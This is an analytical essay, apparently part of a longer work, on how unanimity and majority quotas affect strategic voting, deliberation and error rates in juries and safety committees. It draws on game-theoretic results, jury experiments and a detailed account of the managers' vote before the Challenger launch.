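At a loss ratio of nine, unanimity is too strict. Members who vote strategically partly correct for this, but clumsily, because they can't coordinate which of them will disregard their evidence. A quota of four has about half the loss, and sincere voting is an equilibrium under it.

### Larger juries

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's most surprising result concerns the size of the jury. With sincere voting, a larger unanimous jury is less likely to convict an innocent person, and the probability soon becomes negligible. With strategic voting, it never falls to zero and may even rise as the jury grows. More jurors mean that a unanimous vote by the others looks like stronger evidence, so each juror is more willing to disregard their own doubts. As the jury grows, the probability of convicting an innocent person approaches

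$$\left(\frac{1-p}{p\,r}\right)^{p/(2p-1)}$$

For members who are right 80% of the time and have a loss ratio of nine, the figures are:

| Members (unanimity) | Chance of a yes despite adverse evidence | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 0.46% | 59% |
| 12 | 58% | 0.69% | 65% |
| Very many | close to 100% | 0.84% | 70% |

Twelve sincere voters would unanimously approve only about four dangerous proposals in a billion. Twelve strategic voters approve about seven in a thousand.

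Majority rule produces fewer errors of both kinds. If twelve members need only seven yes votes, sincere voting is an equilibrium at this loss ratio, and the committee approves 0.39% of dangerous proposals and rejects 1.9% of safe ones. Under unanimity, it approves nearly twice as many dangerous proposals and rejects more than thirty times as many safe ones. If jurors behave this way, both sides of the legal debate are wrong to assume that unanimity reduces one error while increasing the other.

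People do sometimes behave this way. In the laboratory, *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found that many subjects under a unanimity rule voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence.

### When members fear a false approval enough

The problem disappears if members consider a false approval bad enough. Suppose the loss ratio is 999 instead of nine. A member with evidence of danger who assumes the other four voted yes sincerely still puts the odds at 64 to 1 that the proposal is safe. But the expected loss from approving is now about 16 times the expected loss from rejecting (999/64), so the member votes no. A member with favourable evidence who makes the same assumption puts the odds at 1,024 to 1, just enough to justify a yes. Everyone therefore votes sincerely, and the false approval rate returns to 0.03%.

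For the committee of five, sincere voting is an equilibrium if the loss ratio is between 64 and 1,024. Above that range, members vote no whatever their evidence. The range shifts upwards as the committee grows:

| Members (unanimity) | Sincere voting is an equilibrium for loss ratios between |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4 and 64 |
| 5 | 64 and 1,024 |
| 7 | 1,024 and 16,384 |
| 12 | about 1 million and 17 million |

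These figures assume that half of all proposals are dangerous. If only one in ten is, the limits are nine times as high, or 576 and 9,216 for five members. Unanimity is the best quota for sincere voters over the same range. The ranges match because the members share a goal, so they have no reason to misreport their evidence when the rule already makes the best use of it. Strategic voting therefore suggests that the quota is too high for the members' own loss ratio, or that the committee is too large for a unanimity rule.

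Members are also more inclined to defer to one another when they respect one another's judgment. If members are right only 60% of the time, five of them will vote sincerely under unanimity at any loss ratio from 3.4 to 7.6, because four unreliable opinions give a member little reason to abandon their own. If members are right 95% of the time, sincere voting requires a loss ratio of at least 6,859.

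### Discussion and mistrials

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors never talk to one another, and a jury that fails to agree acquits. Real juries deliberate, and a split jury ends in a mistrial. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added deliberation and mistrials to the model separately. In each case, he found general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and unanimity does better than any other rule.

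In the original model, a lone holdout frees a defendant whom the other eleven jurors believe guilty. If a hung jury leads to a mistrial, the holdout only sends the case to another jury, which is a smaller loss if the defendant is guilty. In the committee of five at a loss ratio of nine, a member who has evidence against the proposal and assumes the other four will vote yes expects a loss of 0.14 from approving. If a no vote only delays the proposal for tests that would settle the question, and the delay is a tenth as bad as losing a safe proposal, the loss from voting no is 0.1. The member should then vote no, and sincere voting is an equilibrium again. A committee that can send a proposal back for more testing therefore gets more honest votes than one that can only approve or reject.

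Coughlan modelled discussion as a straw poll, a non-binding vote before the real one. If all members have the same preferences, they can report their evidence truthfully in the poll, and the committee then makes the best decision its combined evidence allows, whatever the formal quota. At a loss ratio of nine, the committee of five would approve whenever at least four members had favourable evidence, so even under a unanimity rule it would have the error rates of a quota of four. Compared with strategic voting without discussion, discussion slightly increases false approvals but more than halves the safe proposals that the committee blocks.

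In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) allowed members to talk in any way they liked before voting, over one round or many, in public or in private. They proved that every quota short of unanimity then has the same set of possible equilibrium outcomes. Members can agree on a decision in discussion and then all vote for it. No single vote can change the result, so nobody has a reason to defect. Under unanimity, one member can still overturn the agreement, so the set of possible outcomes is smaller.

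Unanimity's smaller set of possible outcomes is not necessarily a drawback for a committee that approves risks. If approval takes four of five votes, it is an equilibrium for all five members to approve everything regardless of the evidence, because a single no vote would change nothing. Under unanimity it is not, because a member with evidence of danger could block the proposal and would want to. A committee can still reject everything under unanimity, but that is usually the safer failure. Gerardi and Yariv's result describes the outcomes a committee could reach under each rule, but it does not predict which one a real committee will reach.

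### Whether members disclose what they know

Honest discussion is harder when jurors disagree about how much evidence is enough to convict. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2006) gives an example with three jurors, each of whom has one piece of evidence. Two cautious jurors would convict only if all three pieces point to guilt. The third would convict if even one does.

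Suppose the jury must be unanimous and the third juror's evidence points to innocence. The juror's report can change the verdict only if both of the cautious jurors have evidence of guilt, because otherwise they will acquit anyway. In that case the third juror wants a conviction and can get it only by lying. Lying carries no risk, because a juror who learns from the discussion that the defendant is probably innocent can still vote to acquit. A veto thus lets members overstate the case for approval and change their minds later. On a safety committee, an enthusiast might hide a worrying result to win over more cautious colleagues.

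Under majority rule, lying is riskier if jurors don't know how cautious the others are. The third juror's false report might persuade two cautious colleagues to convict when the juror wants them to, or two less cautious colleagues to convict someone whom all the evidence shows to be innocent. By the formula in Austen-Smith and Feddersen, if each piece of evidence is right 80% of the time, a less cautious juror tells the truth as long as the chance that each of the others is cautious is at most 64%. A cautious juror tells the truth as long as that chance is at least 36%. Between those limits, everyone can be honest under majority rule. Austen-Smith and Feddersen proved that under unanimity, full honesty is possible only if the jurors know that they always share the same preferences.

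They also concluded that making members reveal their biases before a discussion works against full disclosure, because it removes the uncertainty that keeps them honest. This is awkward for organisations that require declarations of interest. But such declarations have other benefits, such as letting colleagues discount what an interested member says, and the theorem concerns only whether members can be fully honest, not how much they reveal.

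The theorem also depends on members being able to lie about their evidence without being caught. But much of what a safety committee discusses is test logs and measurements that colleagues can inspect. When members can show their evidence, withholding it looks suspicious, and a cautious member can use the veto to block approval until the enthusiast produces the missing result. Under majority rule, the enthusiast needs to convince only a majority. Unanimity is therefore more likely to suppress information when members rely on private impressions than when they must share their data.

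### Who does the work of finding out

Members must also gather evidence, and each has an incentive to leave that work to the others. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, found that unanimity, or a rule close to it, can be optimal only if the information available to each member is accurate enough. This holds regardless of the members' preferences and the cost of the information.

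The committee of five suggests why. Studying a proposal is worthwhile for a member only if their vote might change the outcome. If half of all proposals are dangerous and everyone votes sincerely, the chance that a given member is pivotal is:

| Members' accuracy | Unanimity | Majority (3 of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 35% |
| 80% | 21% | 15% |
| 95% | 41% | 1.4% |

When evidence is poor, somebody else will probably vote no, so under unanimity a member can expect their work to make no difference. When evidence is good, the others tend to agree, so each member has a real chance of deciding the outcome under unanimity but not under majority rule. Unanimity may therefore lead a panel to work harder when it reviews a familiar technology with reliable tests, and less hard when it faces a new kind of danger.

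Some theorists argue that strict rules encourage effort. Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, describe how a committee that favours a proposal can benefit from committing to demand more evidence than it will later think necessary, because this gives members more reason to look for it. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, found that a designer who can choose both the members and the rule does best with unanimity and a divided committee. One member leans moderately towards one decision and casts the decisive vote, while the others strongly favour the opposite decision and supply the information.

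### How far an expert safety committee fits the model

Several of the model's assumptions fit an expert safety committee badly. Its members talk, often for weeks, and a no vote usually leads to more testing, not permanent rejection. Both make sincere voting more likely. High stakes also help, at least on a small committee, because a loss ratio in the hundreds or thousands is plausible when a false approval could kill many people. A unanimous committee of twelve is more vulnerable to strategic voting, because sincere voting would require a loss ratio above a million.

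The loss ratio that matters, however, is the one members apply when they vote, which may be much lower than society's. An employee who will take the blame for a missed launch date, but only a small share of the blame for a disaster, may vote as if the two errors were about equally bad. A unanimity rule then protects less well than its error rates under sincere voting suggest.

The model also assumes that each member has separate evidence. Pivotal reasoning is persuasive only if a doubter learns something new from the other members' agreement. In the earlier example, a faulty report misleads four committee members on 5% of dangerous proposals, while the fifth has separate evidence. If half of all proposals are dangerous, and the fifth member finds signs of danger while the others all vote yes, the odds that the proposal is safe are only about 2 to 1, instead of 64 to 1. The fifth member should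 then vote no whenever a false approval is at least twice as bad as a false rejection. A member who knows that the others share a source has little reason to defer to them, even if there are many.

Finally, members of the model committee care only about the decision, not their own part in it. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) reports that Feddersen later studied how ethically minded voters would affect such models. A member who believes it is wrong to approve something that looks dangerous will vote no even when pivotal reasoning favors a yes. Social pressure, by contrast, pushes members toward yes, because a lone dissenter faces annoyed colleagues whether or not the vote changes anything.

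## Experiments that changed the jury's rule

The theory of strategic voting predicts that requiring unanimity can lead juries to convict more innocent people. Courts cannot check this because they do not know for certain which defendants are innocent. Experimenters can set up artificial juries in which they know the correct verdict. They can also show one filmed trial to many mock juries and vary only the number of votes needed for a verdict. In Arizona, researchers got permission to film real jury deliberations.

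### Voting on a private clue

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey had groups of subjects act as juries. Each subject received a private clue about which of two states was true, one representing guilt and the other innocence, and the group then voted. The researchers varied the group size (three or six), the voting rule (majority or unanimity) and whether the group took a straw poll first.

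Many subjects voted against their own clues under unanimity, but the verdicts did not fit the theory so well. To see what it predicts, suppose that each clue is right 70% of the time and that members consider both errors equally bad. The share of innocent defendants convicted would then be:

| Group and quota | Sincere voting | Strategic voting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 (majority) | 21.6% | 21.6% |
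| 3 of 3 (unanimity) | 2.7% | 14% |
| 4 of 6 (majority) | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 6 of 6 (unanimity) | 0.07% | 19% |

If jurors vote strategically, unanimity should still protect the innocent better than majority rule in groups of three, though by much less than if they voted sincerely. In groups of six, strategic jurors should convict more than twice as many innocent people under unanimity as under majority rule. In the experiment, however, groups of six convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity.

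The researchers could explain both the individual votes and the verdicts with a model called quantal response equilibrium, which assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes err, most often when the two options are almost equally good, and that everyone allows for the errors of others. Errors have uneven effects under unanimity, because one mistaken vote to acquit blocks a conviction that the other five jurors support.

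Suppose that in a unanimous group of six, members with a clue of innocence vote to convict half the time, and members with a clue of guilt mistakenly vote to acquit one time in ten. The group then convicts 5.7% of innocent defendants. A group under majority rule whose members vote against their clue one time in ten convicts 10.7%. But the unanimous group also acquits 77% of guilty defendants, compared with 33% under majority rule.

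Mistakes made the laboratory juries more cautious under unanimity only because some of the mistakes were votes to acquit. On a committee where a confused or inattentive member tends to go along with the rest, mistakes would make approval easier.

In many committees, members vote one after another, so later members know how earlier ones voted. According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, Dekel and Piccione showed in 2000 that the theory's odd predictions also hold for this procedure. A strategic member under unanimity already votes as if everyone else had voted yes, so hearing earlier members vote yes doesn't change how they vote.

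### Talking before the vote

In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) let subjects exchange messages before voting, whereas in a straw poll members can share only a yes or a no. They compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, both in groups whose members all wanted the same outcome and in groups whose members had conflicting interests.

Without communication, the three rules produced significantly different outcomes, in the direction theory predicts. With communication, the differences were much smaller and decisions improved under every rule. Subjects sent their messages to the whole group and consistently revealed their private information. They were more candid than the jurors in Austen-Smith and Feddersen's theorem, who lie whenever lying benefits them.

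This result depends on subjects being able to talk for free. When experimenters charge them for communicating, the differences between the rules return, because only groups that must be unanimous keep talking as much as before. Adding an expert to the group increases the amount of talk but doesn't necessarily improve the decision.

On a real committee, a member who raises a doubt late in a review may have to write it up, defend it and answer for the delay. The quota probably matters more there than it did among Goeree and Yariv's subjects, who faced no such burdens, because a majority that already has enough votes has little reason to encourage a reluctant colleague to speak.

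### What the quota does to the verdict

Mock juries resemble real juries more closely than groups with private clues do, because jurors all hear the same witnesses and disagree about what the testimony means. Davis, Kerr and colleagues (1975), in *The decision processes of 6- and 12-person mock juries*, had 720 college students listen to a simulated rape trial and deliberate in juries of six or twelve. Some juries had to be unanimous, and others needed two thirds of the votes. Neither the quota nor the size of the jury significantly affected the verdicts, although the time juries spent deliberating and the number of polls they took did change.

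Davis and colleagues also tested several models of how a jury turns its members' opinions into a verdict. The best-fitting model was a two-thirds majority, in which the jury returned a verdict when two thirds of the jurors favoured it. The juries seem to have followed this informal rule whatever quota the experimenters had given them.

Friedman and Shaver, in *The Effect on Jury Deliberations and Decisions in Mock Criminal Cases*, also found no effect of quota or jury size on the conviction rate, though the rate differed between the two cases they used. The quota did seem to affect participation in the discussion, which was lowest on twelve-member juries that did not have to be unanimous.

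Changing the jury's rule has a small effect on verdicts partly because the majority on the first ballot usually prevails. In the large field study behind *The American Jury* (1966), described in the review *Jury Decision Making*, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that this happened about nine times in ten. The dissenting justices in *Johnson v. Louisiana* cited the remaining tenth as evidence that a minority can persuade its colleagues.

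When the minority gives way this often, a unanimity rule can lose most of its added protection. Suppose the committee of five must be unanimous to approve a proposal, but its doubters give way nine times in ten when the first ballot shows a majority for approval. The first ballot shows such a majority for 5.8% of dangerous proposals, and the committee approves 5.2% of them. If the doubters always stood firm, it would approve 0.03%.

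According to *A Jury of One*, minorities on mock juries persuade their colleagues more easily when they argue for acquittal than when they argue for conviction. This advantage probably comes partly from the law, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a juror who wants to acquit only has to show that a doubt exists. A safety committee gives its doubters similar help only if its rules require the supporters of a proposal to prove that it is safe. If the doubters on the committee of five prevailed half the time, false approvals would fall to 2.9%, which is still about 90 times the rate with firm doubters.

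Friedman and Shaver also found that jurors needed less certainty than expected. The average level of perceived guilt among guilty votes was 70%. If that figure is the jurors' threshold, they treated convicting an innocent defendant as about 2.3 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. At that loss ratio, strategic voting on a unanimous jury of twelve whose members are each right 80% of the time would convict 4.3% of innocent defendants, against 0.69% at a loss ratio of nine. People may therefore give an error little extra weight when they vote, even if they know it is grave.

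### How long the majority listens

The justices who decided *Johnson v. Louisiana* in 1972 disagreed, with little evidence either way, about what jurors do once a majority has enough votes for a verdict. Justice White, writing for the Court, expected the majority to keep listening until discussion had lost its power to persuade. The dissenters expected jurors to stop deliberating as soon as they had the votes, or to give the minority no more than "polite and academic conversation".

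In *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005) analysed recordings of 50 real jury deliberations. Between 1998 and 2001, the Arizona Supreme Court let researchers film civil trials and the deliberations that followed, to evaluate a reform that allowed jurors to discuss the evidence during breaks. Each jury had eight members, and six had to agree.

White was right that the juries generally debated the issues at length. But jurors knew they did not need to settle every disagreement, and some majorities were dismissive towards holdouts whose votes they did not need. In questionnaires after the trial, jurors whose juries had split rated their deliberations as less thorough and their colleagues as less open-minded than jurors on unanimous juries did. Both the outvoted jurors and members of the majority gave these lower ratings.

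The ratings are weaker evidence than the recordings. All 50 juries worked under the same quota, so the comparison is between juries that agreed and juries that split, and a hard case could cause both the split and the dissatisfaction. The recordings show directly how jurors treated a colleague whose vote they did not need.

A common argument for lower quotas is that they protect a group from an unreasonable member. Justice Powell thought that dropping unanimity could mean fewer juries deadlocked by an irrational or bribed juror. Diamond and colleagues found no evidence that the outvoted jurors were irrational or eccentric, or that they favoured either plaintiffs or defendants. The lower quota mostly silenced jurors with a defensible reading of the evidence, and a committee that approves risks needs to hear from such people.

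Holdouts were in an especially awkward position when the jury went on to set damages against a defendant they thought was not liable. A safety committee puts a member in the same position when it approves a proposal over that member's objection and then decides on safeguards. The objector may know the most about what could go wrong, but has already lost the argument, and the others do not need the objector's vote.

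Some American states try to give the minority a hearing without giving it a veto. When Diamond and colleagues wrote, eighteen states required unanimity in civil cases, and three more accepted a non-unanimous verdict after six hours of deliberation. The remaining states accepted majorities of between two thirds and five sixths. The six-hour rule gives the minority time to argue before it can be outvoted, though a stubborn majority can simply wait. Diamond and colleagues preferred full unanimity, concluding that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

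### How often juries deadlock

The main drawback of unanimity is the hung jury, which cannot agree on a verdict. The National Center for State Courts' *Hung Juries* reports an average rate of 6.2% of criminal jury trials in 30 large urban courts, ranging from 0.1% in one court to 14.8% in another. The center's later summary, *A Profile of Hung Juries*, reports that about 1,600 of 33,000 jury trials hung, or roughly 5%.

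Federal criminal juries, which must also be unanimous, hung in only 2.5% of trials between 1980 and 1997. Since nearly all of these courts had the same quota, something else must explain most of the variation in how often juries hung. In *Are Hung Juries a Problem?*, Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues (2002) studied nearly 400 felony trials in four courts. They found that juries were more likely to hang when the evidence was weak, when deliberations were difficult, and when jurors thought the law or the prosecution was unfair. Prosecutors can reduce deadlock by bringing stronger cases, and sponsors of risky projects can do the same by running more tests before asking for approval.

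Lowering the quota would prevent fewer deadlocks than its supporters might expect. Diamond and colleagues point out that 58% of hung criminal juries ended with at least three holdouts, so they would still have hung under a rule requiring ten votes of twelve. Such a rule would cut the average rate of hung juries from 6.2% to about 3.6%.

Even a 6.2% deadlock rate is low. If twelve jurors were each right 80% of the time, judged independently and never changed their minds, they would unanimously convict only 7% of guilty defendants and would nearly always deadlock on the rest. For independent jurors to agree as often as real ones do, each would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Real jurors agree because they hear the same evidence and persuade one another. Their twelve votes provide much less evidence than twelve independent opinions would, so Condorcet's formula would greatly overstate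 how certain their verdict is.

### What small experiments can detect

Experiments with mock juries are expensive because each jury of twelve provides only one verdict. For their book *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington recruited volunteers from the real jury pools of three Massachusetts counties, where 75% to 85% of the people they asked agreed to take part (Saltzburg 1985, *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*). The volunteers watched a re-enactment of a real murder trial, with a sitting judge and two practising attorneys in their usual roles. The defendant had stabbed a man outside a bar and claimed self-defence.

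Hastie and his co-authors randomly assigned a third of the juries to a rule requiring unanimity, a third to one requiring ten votes and a third to one requiring eight. Each juror privately recorded a verdict before the discussion, which the researchers filmed. A jury that declared itself deadlocked heard a recorded appeal from the judge to try again.

The experiment produced 69 juries, 23 for each quota. If the real rates of deadlock were 6.2% under unanimity and 3.6% under a quota of ten, 23 juries would produce one or two deadlocks under unanimity and about one under a quota of ten. An experiment would need about 1,100 juries per quota, or some 26,000 jurors in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. A moderate effect of the quota on verdicts may therefore exist even when a small experiment finds no significant effect.

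An experiment can also miss an effect because of the trial it uses. Of sixteen mock juries in one experiment under Michigan's five-sixths rule, ten had enough votes for a verdict before anyone spoke, so the discussion could hardly matter. Researchers who used closer cases and larger samples found that larger juries hang more often, which earlier experiments had missed. The quota, like jury size, should matter most in close cases, and an experiment with a one-sided case provides little evidence about them.

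Mock trials also have no known right answer. Hastie's experiment used a real case, but the verdict in that case was only a jury's opinion. Researchers can count how often each quota leads to a conviction, but not how many of those convictions are false approvals. They can measure that directly only in experiments with artificial clues.

### From jurors to safety committees

Juries decide what happened, while safety committees also decide how much risk to accept. In *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups* (2018), groups discussed freely and then chose between lotteries. The member with the median preference had a significant influence on the group's choice.

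The experiment's result matters for unanimity, although the experiment did not compare quotas. Suppose the highest chances of disaster that a committee's five members would accept are 1 in 100, 1 in 300, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 10,000. If every member stands firm, unanimity limits the committee to 1 in 10,000. If discussion moves the members to the median limit, the committee accepts 1 in 1,000, ten times the risk, and the final vote may still be unanimous.

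Laboratory subjects know how accurate their clues are, so they can work out how much weight a colleague's vote deserves. A safety committee that reviews a new kind of hazard does not know whether its members are right 60% or 95% of the time, and strategic voting has very different effects at those two levels. Subjects also have the advantage of separate clues, whereas committee members often read the same test report.

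No experiment reproduces a rare catastrophe. Subjects lose only a small payment if they are wrong, and the verdicts of student mock juries do not send anyone to prison. The committee of five approves 0.67% of dangerous proposals under a quota of four and 0.03% under unanimity. Reliably detecting that difference would take roughly 1,300 committees for each rule, all reviewing a dangerous proposal.

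The experiments also leave out the effect of dissent on careers. Jurors are strangers who part after the verdict, and nobody promotes or dismisses them for it. Members of a safety committee keep working with the people they obstructed, and some report to an executive who wants approval. Dissent is therefore riskier for them than for jurors, and doubters on these committees probably give way more readily than the jury figures suggest.

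The Arizona recordings are the best guide to a committee's discussions, because the jurors were adults deciding real disputes, and they were dismissive towards some holdouts even though nobody's career depended on the result. Any committee that can approve a hazard by six votes of eight also lets its majority dismiss holdouts. To find out whether this happens, the committee can ask outvoted members after each decision whether anyone answered their objections.

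## The Challenger launch: a unanimous poll of managers after the engineers objected

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the booster motors for NASA's space shuttle objected to a launch in the cold. The company's managers then polled only themselves and voted unanimously to recommend launching. A holdout on an Arizona jury had a vote, even though the majority could disregard it, but the engineers had none. NASA launched the shuttle Challenger the next morning. It broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

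President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* is still the main source on the decision. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, notes that the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. NASA did not record the calls that evening, so the account rests on testimony and private notes, and the witnesses sometimes disagree.

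The accident began at a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Cold rubber is stiff, so a ring might move into place too slowly to hold back the hot gas. In December 1982, NASA had listed the seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle, because engineers could not count on the second ring once pressure had bent the joint open.

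### How NASA approved a launch

The launch needed approval at every level, from the contractors up to NASA headquarters, as in Sah and Stiglitz's model of a chain of managers. Contractors certified their parts in writing, and project managers at NASA's centres reviewed the certificates. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in Houston, reviewed the results, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, chaired a final flight readiness review about two weeks before launch.

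From 48 hours before launch, a Mission Management Team dealt with new problems. Allan McDonald, who represented the booster contractor at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that Moore polled everyone aloud at a meeting on the day before a scheduled launch, and that each contractor had to say whether it was ready. Aldrich and Moore asked about readiness again 20 minutes and 9 minutes before lift-off.

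In the last of these polls, managers gave only "a concurrence that we know of no reason not to proceed", Aldrich told the Rogers Commission. He said the launch team could have completed the countdown without them. Once a flight had passed its readiness review, it would launch unless somebody reported a problem, so the managers at the top depended on people further down to report it.

In July 1985, after hot gas had eroded a second O-ring on an earlier flight, NASA placed a launch constraint, a formal block, on later flights. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, could waive it, and it was waived six consecutive times before Challenger's last flight. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of the constraint or the waivers.

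### The advice against launching

On the afternoon of 27 January, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch pad to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit, about −6 °C. The Mission Management Team worried about frozen pipes and asked its members to call if any problems arose. In Utah, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the booster motors, were more worried about the O-rings.

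Thiokol raised the problem with Marshall in a first call at 5:45 p.m., Florida time. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects, understood the company to be recommending a delay and suggested warning Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, understood only that some questions needed answers. Reinartz told the commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter higher.

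A second call began at 8:45 p.m. with 16 participants from Marshall and 18 from Thiokol, in Utah, Alabama and Florida. The engineers had prepared their charts so hurriedly that most were handwritten. Their main evidence came from a flight in January 1985, when the O-rings were at about 53 °F (12 °C), the lowest temperature of any flight. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, had inspected those boosters afterwards and found that gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and left the grease behind it as black as coal. NASA's managers pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75 °F. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the warm flight was much slighter, but he could not quantify the effect of cold.

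Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented the conclusion that the shuttle should not launch below 53 °F. The forecast for the O-rings was 29 °F. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programmes, for his own recommendation, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

Mulloy disputed the reasoning, and George Hardy, the deputy director of science and engineering at Marshall, said he was appalled by it. But Hardy added that he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection, so the objection was in effect a veto. Kilminster then asked for five minutes to talk privately.

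### Four votes

In Utah, four senior managers and about ten engineers muted their line and talked for half an hour. According to Boisjoly, Jerald Mason, the most senior of the managers, opened by saying that a management decision was necessary. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint on a pad, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Each stopped when he thought nobody was listening.

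Mason then polled the managers. He explained to the Rogers Commission that he had left the engineers out because "we had already established that we were not going to be unanimous". The four who voted were:

- Mason, senior vice president in charge of the Utah operations
- Calvin Wiggins, head of the space division, who reported to Mason
- Kilminster, who reported to Wiggins
- Lund, the vice president for engineering

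Of the four, only Lund spoke for the engineers, and he had presented their advice earlier that evening. Mason asked him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and the other three all voted to launch.

Mason told the commission he had meant only that the data could not settle the question, so it needed judgment instead of calculation. Rogers asked whether the remark had put pressure on a subordinate to change his mind. "Well, I hope not, but it could be interpreted that way," Mason said.

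The managers had two technical reasons for approving the launch. Tests suggested that the first ring could lose three times as much material as it had in the January 1985 flight and still seal. If it did not seal, they believed the second ring was already in position to do so. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that the second ring could not be counted as a back-up under NASA's own list of critical parts. Mason replied that it did work as one for the first fraction of a second after ignition. The vote was unanimous partly because all four managers accepted the same mistaken argument, and agreement is weak evidence when it comes from a shared error.

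### The question on the line

At about 11 p.m., Kilminster came back on the line and read out the reasons for launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed it and faxed it to Florida.

Boisjoly still disagreed. He testified that he had said all he could, and that managers have the right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. Nobody had asked for his vote, and he did not help write the final chart. Mason admitted to the Rogers Commission that he had not told NASA how divided the engineers were, though he thought the earlier discussion had made the division clear enough. Reinartz said he had not known of the split.

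McDonald, who was at the launch site with Mulloy and Reinartz, objected after the call ended. He said that he would cancel the launch because of the O-rings, the ice on the pad and the rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters. He was told that this was not his concern and that his views would be passed on as advice.

At 5 a.m., Reinartz and Mulloy told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the discussion had resolved it. Lucas testified that he understood there to be "a unanimous position between Thiokol and the Marshall Space Flight Center". Thiokol's recommendation rested on a unanimous vote of four managers, taken after a dispute among engineers. Lucas did not tell Aldrich or Moore about the concern, since he was outside the chain that approved launches. Reinartz was in that chain, but he did not tell them either.

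### The four questions

Three bodies dealt with the launch in the fifteen hours before liftoff, and none had a rule that set both who could vote and how many votes were needed in a dispute like this one.

| | Thiokol's private discussion | The call with Marshall | The Mission Management Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who voted | Four managers, with about ten engineers present but not polled | Nobody; Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed | NASA managers and contractors, when polled |
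| How many had to agree | No written quota; all four did | Nobody could object | No written quota; Aldrich weighed the answers |
| What happened otherwise | The advice against launching stood | Marshall would have taken that advice to Aldrich | The countdown continued |
| Who could overrule | NASA could still refuse to launch | Aldrich or Moore, who did not know of the call | Moore |

If the four managers had failed to agree, Thiokol's advice against launching would have stood, and Hardy would not have gone against it. Reinartz testified that he would then have taken the case to Aldrich. Rogers asked Mason whether he had realised that he and his colleagues were in effect deciding to launch, and Mason said yes.

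The protection a unanimous vote of four provides depends on how the chair picks the four. Suppose, as in the committee of five, that each person wrongly approves a dangerous proposal 20% of the time and that errors are independent. Four people named in advance would all approve it 0.16% of the time. If the chair instead listens to fourteen people and then polls four who think it is safe, the proposal passes whenever at least four of the fourteen are mistaken, which happens 30% of the time.

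Mason did not go that far, since he chose the voters by rank and one of them had just recommended against the launch. But the three other voters worked under Mason. If they had followed his lead, their votes would have added nothing to his, and the chance of a false approval would have been 20%, the same as for one person. A unanimity rule therefore protects against false approvals only if the committee fixes the list of voters before anyone has spoken, and it protects less if one voter manages the rest.

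The call with Marshall worked by consensus, and silence counted as consent. The doubters in Utah had more reason than most people to keep quiet. Most of the people on the call were junior to the managers who had just announced the decision, and a Thiokol engineer who spoke up would have contradicted his own company in front of its customer. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer".

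### Who had to prove what

Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had moved. Thiokol was used to defending its readiness to fly before sceptical NASA managers, but that evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". They could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail, so they gave way. The astronaut Robert Crippen told the Rogers Commission that the philosophy of human spaceflight had always been "Prove to me we're ready to fly", and that if NASA had reversed it, that was a serious mistake.

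The change mattered because the evidence was inconclusive, as Kilminster's fax said. Inconclusive evidence stops a launch if its sponsors must show that it is safe, but not if the objectors must show that it is dangerous. Thiokol was partly responsible for the lack of evidence. Boisjoly and Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how quickly cold rubber springs back, but broken test machines and competing priorities had delayed them.

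The loss ratio *r* is the harm of a disaster divided by the harm of a needless delay. A committee that weighs the two consistently should reject a proposal when the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). At a ratio of 99, it rejects anything with more than a 1% chance of disaster. Someone who cancels a launch only when 80% sure that it is dangerous acts as if *r* were 0.25, which makes a needless delay four times as bad as losing the crew. Demanding absolute proof of danger implies a ratio close to zero. None of the managers valued the crew's lives so little, but the question they were trying to answer led them to the same decision as someone who did.

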